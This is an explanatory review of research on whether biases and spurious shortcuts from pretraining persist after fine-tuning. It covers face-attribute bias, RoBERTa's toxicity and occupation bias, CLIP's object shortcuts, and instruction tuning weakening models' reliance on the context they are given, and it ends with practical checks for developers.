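Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pretrained one network to tell men from women in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and three others to recognize hats, bangs or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each network on 1,024 pictures to recognize 11 other traits, such as earrings.

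They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is how often the model predicts a trait that a person doesn't have. Pretraining on gender increased this difference for only four of the 11 traits. Such pretraining mattered more when the trait was strongly linked to gender in the fine-tuning data and when gender was easier to recognize than the trait. The disadvantage disappeared with more pictures, at around 512 for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

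In a second experiment, the researchers changed the fine-tuning data for MoCo, a network pretrained on images without labels. In the test pictures, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. The table shows what happened when they raised that share in the fine-tuning data only. The ranking score is the probability that the model ranks a random face with the trait above a random face without it.

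| Women among people with eye bags, fine-tuning data | Ranking score | False positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | −27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | −5 points |

Most of these gains don't require new pictures. Reweighting the existing pictures to imitate the 30% mix shrank the gap from 45 to 34 points and lowered the ranking score by less than 0.01.

However, the model already learned to link eye bags with men from the fine-tuning data at 20%. The table therefore shows that developers can reduce the final model's bias, but not how much of that bias came from pretraining.

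### When the words are missing

Results for language models are more complicated. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model, on two tasks: identifying people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, and detecting toxicity in almost 130,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions. Before fine-tuning, they altered the model's social biases by adding noise to its word vectors, applying a debiasing method, or replacing all its weights with random ones.

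These changes made little difference to the final classifiers. Even after debiasing, the model was 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly from a biography that had used "he" as from one that had used "she". The fine-tuning data explained much more of the bias. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the accuracy ratio between "she" and "he" biographies was 6.5% higher, while a large change in the pretrained model's bias was associated with only a 0.5% change in that ratio.

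Balancing the fine-tuning data hardly helped. Steed and colleagues removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of both pronouns, but the pattern of bias across occupations stayed almost the same (a correlation of 0.94). Even with equal numbers, biographies of men and women may still differ in many other words.

The researchers also deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term, such as "gay", from the toxicity data. A model trained on the remaining comments without pretraining no longer showed the original pattern of bias (its correlation with that pattern was 0.09), but RoBERTa still did (0.93) and labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. RoBERTa had probably learned from the web that people often use the word as an insult, and the fine-tuning data no longer contained anything to correct that.

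### What separates the results

The experiments differ in which weights the researchers trained and in whether the fine-tuning data contained the cue.

| Shortcut | Weights trained | Cue in the fine-tuning data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | Last layer | Absent | Survives |
| Yellow square | All | Absent | Survives, but weaker |
| Yellow square | Last layer | Equally common in every class | Partly survives |
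| Yellow square | All | Equally common in every class | Disappears |
| Gender as a sign of eye bags | All | Less strongly linked to the trait | Shrinks |
| Gender as a sign of age | Last layer or all | Equally common in both classes | Survives |
| Identity terms as a sign of toxicity | All | Absent | Survives |

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze most of the network. That explanation fits the yellow square result, but not the gender and age result. For the latter, Salman and colleagues pretrained a network to tell young faces from old ones, using 4,000 young women and 4,000 old men but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. They then fine-tuned it on 2,500 faces from each group. Even when they fine-tuned the whole network, it remained more sensitive to gender than one whose pretraining data had also been balanced.

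A shortage of pictures can't easily explain this either, since 10,000 is well above the 4,096 at which the bias for eye bags disappeared. The choice of task may matter more. Salman's network had already learned to predict age partly from gender, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's could recognize gender but had not yet linked it to eye bags.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, offer a rule of thumb that fits most of these results. Pretraining can help a model handle inputs unlike its fine-tuning data, but it doesn't protect the model from biases in that data. They found that fine-tuning on a very small unbiased dataset can produce a more robust model than fine-tuning on a large, varied but biased dataset.

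In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) show that a model can still rely on a spurious cue after ordinary fine-tuning, and they propose a training method that targets this reliance. *SWiFT* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on reweighted data made models fairer on some datasets but sometimes left them less fair than the original pretrained model.

### Baby pacifiers without babies

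Most of the image experiments above used networks much smaller than CLIP, with far less pretraining data. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, studied CLIP itself. To find its shortcuts, they ran an object detector on ImageNet photos and calculated, for each class and each detected object $s$,

$$\delta(s)=\text{accuracy with } s-\text{accuracy without } s.$$

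A large difference can also come from a feature that really helps identify the class, such as the yellow of many taxis, so a person has to review the list. For CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, it included the following:

| Class | Other object | Drop in accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Baby pacifier | baby | 62.1 points |
| Can opener | can | 45.2 points |
| Eraser | hand | 18.5 points |
| Whistle | ring | 15.2 points |
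| Pencil sharpener | pencil | 8.4 points |

CLIP most often confused the pacifiers with water bottles, so the researchers fine-tuned it on those two classes, training only the final layers that produce the image and text vectors. They added several terms of similar form to CLIP's contrastive loss. These terms pull together the vectors of examples in the same group and push different groups apart. Some group examples by class, and others also divide each class by the cue, for example separating pacifiers with a baby from those without.

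The next table gives accuracy for the worst group and a score for how well a heat map of the model's evidence overlaps the object. It includes results for Waterbirds, the test with birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds.

| Training | Pacifiers: accuracy | Pacifiers: overlap | Waterbirds: accuracy | Waterbirds: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 0.380 | 44.9% | 0.479 |
| Ordinary classifier loss | 96.2% | 0.454 | 54.4% | 0.139 |
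| CLIP's own loss | 91.7% | 0.571 | 77.1% | 0.128 |
| CLIP's loss with added terms | 96.2% | 0.645 | 77.5% | 0.499 |

The abstract reports a 23-point gain on Waterbirds over the ordinary classifier loss, but the added terms gained only 0.4 points over fine-tuning on CLIP's own loss. On pacifiers, the ordinary classifier loss did as well as the new method, though the test had only 50 images per class.

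The added terms mainly changed which parts of the images the heat maps highlighted. That could matter if a model identifies pacifiers by the baby's face and later has to recognize one in a drawer. But heat maps are a rough guide to what a network uses, and a test on new pictures without babies would be more convincing. Yang and colleagues also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on the worst group, which requires validation images labeled for the cue.

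### Does bias in CLIP predict bias in an assistant?

In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) took CLIP models from a collection of 29 and adapted them to work with a language model whose weights stayed fixed. They then tested the combined models on answering questions and writing captions. Across 28 comparisons covering several measures and traits, they found no consistent relationship between bias before this training and bias after it. The models' internal representations also became more alike during training, which may explain why their original differences mattered so little.

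This is good evidence against choosing a CLIP model for an assistant by its bias score alone. Assistants could still inherit bias from CLIP, because if all the CLIP models passed on about the same amount, ranking them would reveal no relationship. The scores also depend on the test images. For example, the model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures with guitars.

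Two studies found more inheritance in language models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traced biases in reasoning and decision-making mainly to pretraining and, to a lesser extent, to randomness in training. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) found that social biases can carry over when people adapt a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning, and that no prompt-based remedy worked consistently.

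In medical imaging, an internal sign of a shortcut can persist after fine-tuning without clearly affecting the diagnosis. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a network pretrained on ImageNet photos. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one attention head focused on the corner, where hospitals often print text, instead of the lungs. After full fine-tuning on X-rays, it still did so in 121 of them.

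Switching off the corresponding head in a fine-tuned classifier changed 4.9% of diagnoses for the affected X-rays and 5.2% for the rest. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. Alternatively, the text may have had little influence on the diagnoses.

### Context reliance rises, then falls

Developers turn a language model into an assistant partly through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers. Many requests come with a document or table, so this training should teach a model to use the text in its prompt. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that models get better at this at first, but the improvement doesn't last.

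One study tested models throughout instruction tuning on prompts that contradicted memorized facts. Llama2-7B initially gave the answer from the prompt about 30% of the time. This rose to 60% early in training, then fell to around 35%, while average scores on standard tests kept improving. The same rise and fall occurred with Pythia and Mistral models and with three instruction datasets. Telling the model to prioritize the context did not prevent the decline.

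The researchers tested several explanations by removing examples from Alpaca, one of the datasets:

- About 5% of the examples mentioned countries or their capitals. Removing them did not prevent the decline on questions about capitals, so the model was not just learning those facts again.
- Only about 30% of the examples came with a context. Training on these alone did not prevent the decline either.
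- From the examples with a context, the researchers then removed the quarter whose answers the model could predict best without it. Context reliance now barely fell.

The cause therefore seems to be examples in which the context repeats facts the model learned in pretraining, such as a biography of Lionel Messi followed by a question about which country he plays for. The model can answer from memory or from the text, so these examples don't train it to rely on the text over memory.

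The loss explains why fine-tuning can first teach a model to use the context and later shift it toward memory. If the model gives the right answer probability $p$, the loss $-\log p$ pushes that answer's score up with strength $1-p$. Suppose $p$ starts at 0.1 for examples that require the context and 0.6 for those that don't. The pushes are then 0.9 and 0.4, so the model mostly learns to use the context. Once the probabilities reach 0.95 and 0.8, the pushes are 0.05 and 0.2. The examples that don't require the context now have more influence, and the model can improve on them by relying on memory.

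Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a network with one attention layer. Under their assumptions, the first training step shifts probability from the memorized answer to the in-context answer, and the second shifts probability the other way. Real models are far more complicated, but the experiment with filtered data supports the same explanation.

The remedies had limited success. Adding passages with swapped names, as Longpre and colleagues had done, made models rely more on the context for altered biographies, but not for famous quotations with new endings. With Alpaca, adding these passages also lowered accuracy on an ordinary reading test from 76% to 62%. Updating only the weights that control attention helped on one of the three sets of conflicts and could lower scores on standard tests.

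Later work supports the view that the training examples matter. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) also found that instruction tuning can weaken a model's use of text supplied by the user. In the paper's 2024 version, they report that examples requiring such text were rare in three instruction datasets. They marked those examples with a special token during training, and users could later add the token to make the model rely more on their text.

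Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models trained on examples that included a context relied more on the text they received and less on memory. Differences in training data could also help explain why post-training made memorized answers less common in Qwen3 models but more common in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

### What to check when adapting a model

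Testing a model for a suspected shortcut before and after fine-tuning, with the same inputs, helps separate inherited shortcuts from those that come from the fine-tuning data. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses the second kind. For a small model, training another copy from scratch on the fine-tuning data gives a useful comparison.

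It also helps to count how often the cue appears with each class in the fine-tuning data. If the cue never appears, adding even many ordinary examples may not help. The zoo would need pictures of several kinds of animal in snow, not just more pictures of polar bears without snow. If the shortcut remains after that and most of the network was frozen, the next step is to train more layers.

The test should measure worst-group accuracy as well as average accuracy. When nobody knows which cue to suspect, Yang and colleagues' method can identify candidate cues for a person to review.

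A developer can save copies of a language model during instruction tuning and test each on prompts that contradict memorized facts. The last copy may score best on standard tests but rely less on the user's documents than an earlier one. These prompts should resemble the intended use, since the remedy that helped with biographies did nothing for quotations.
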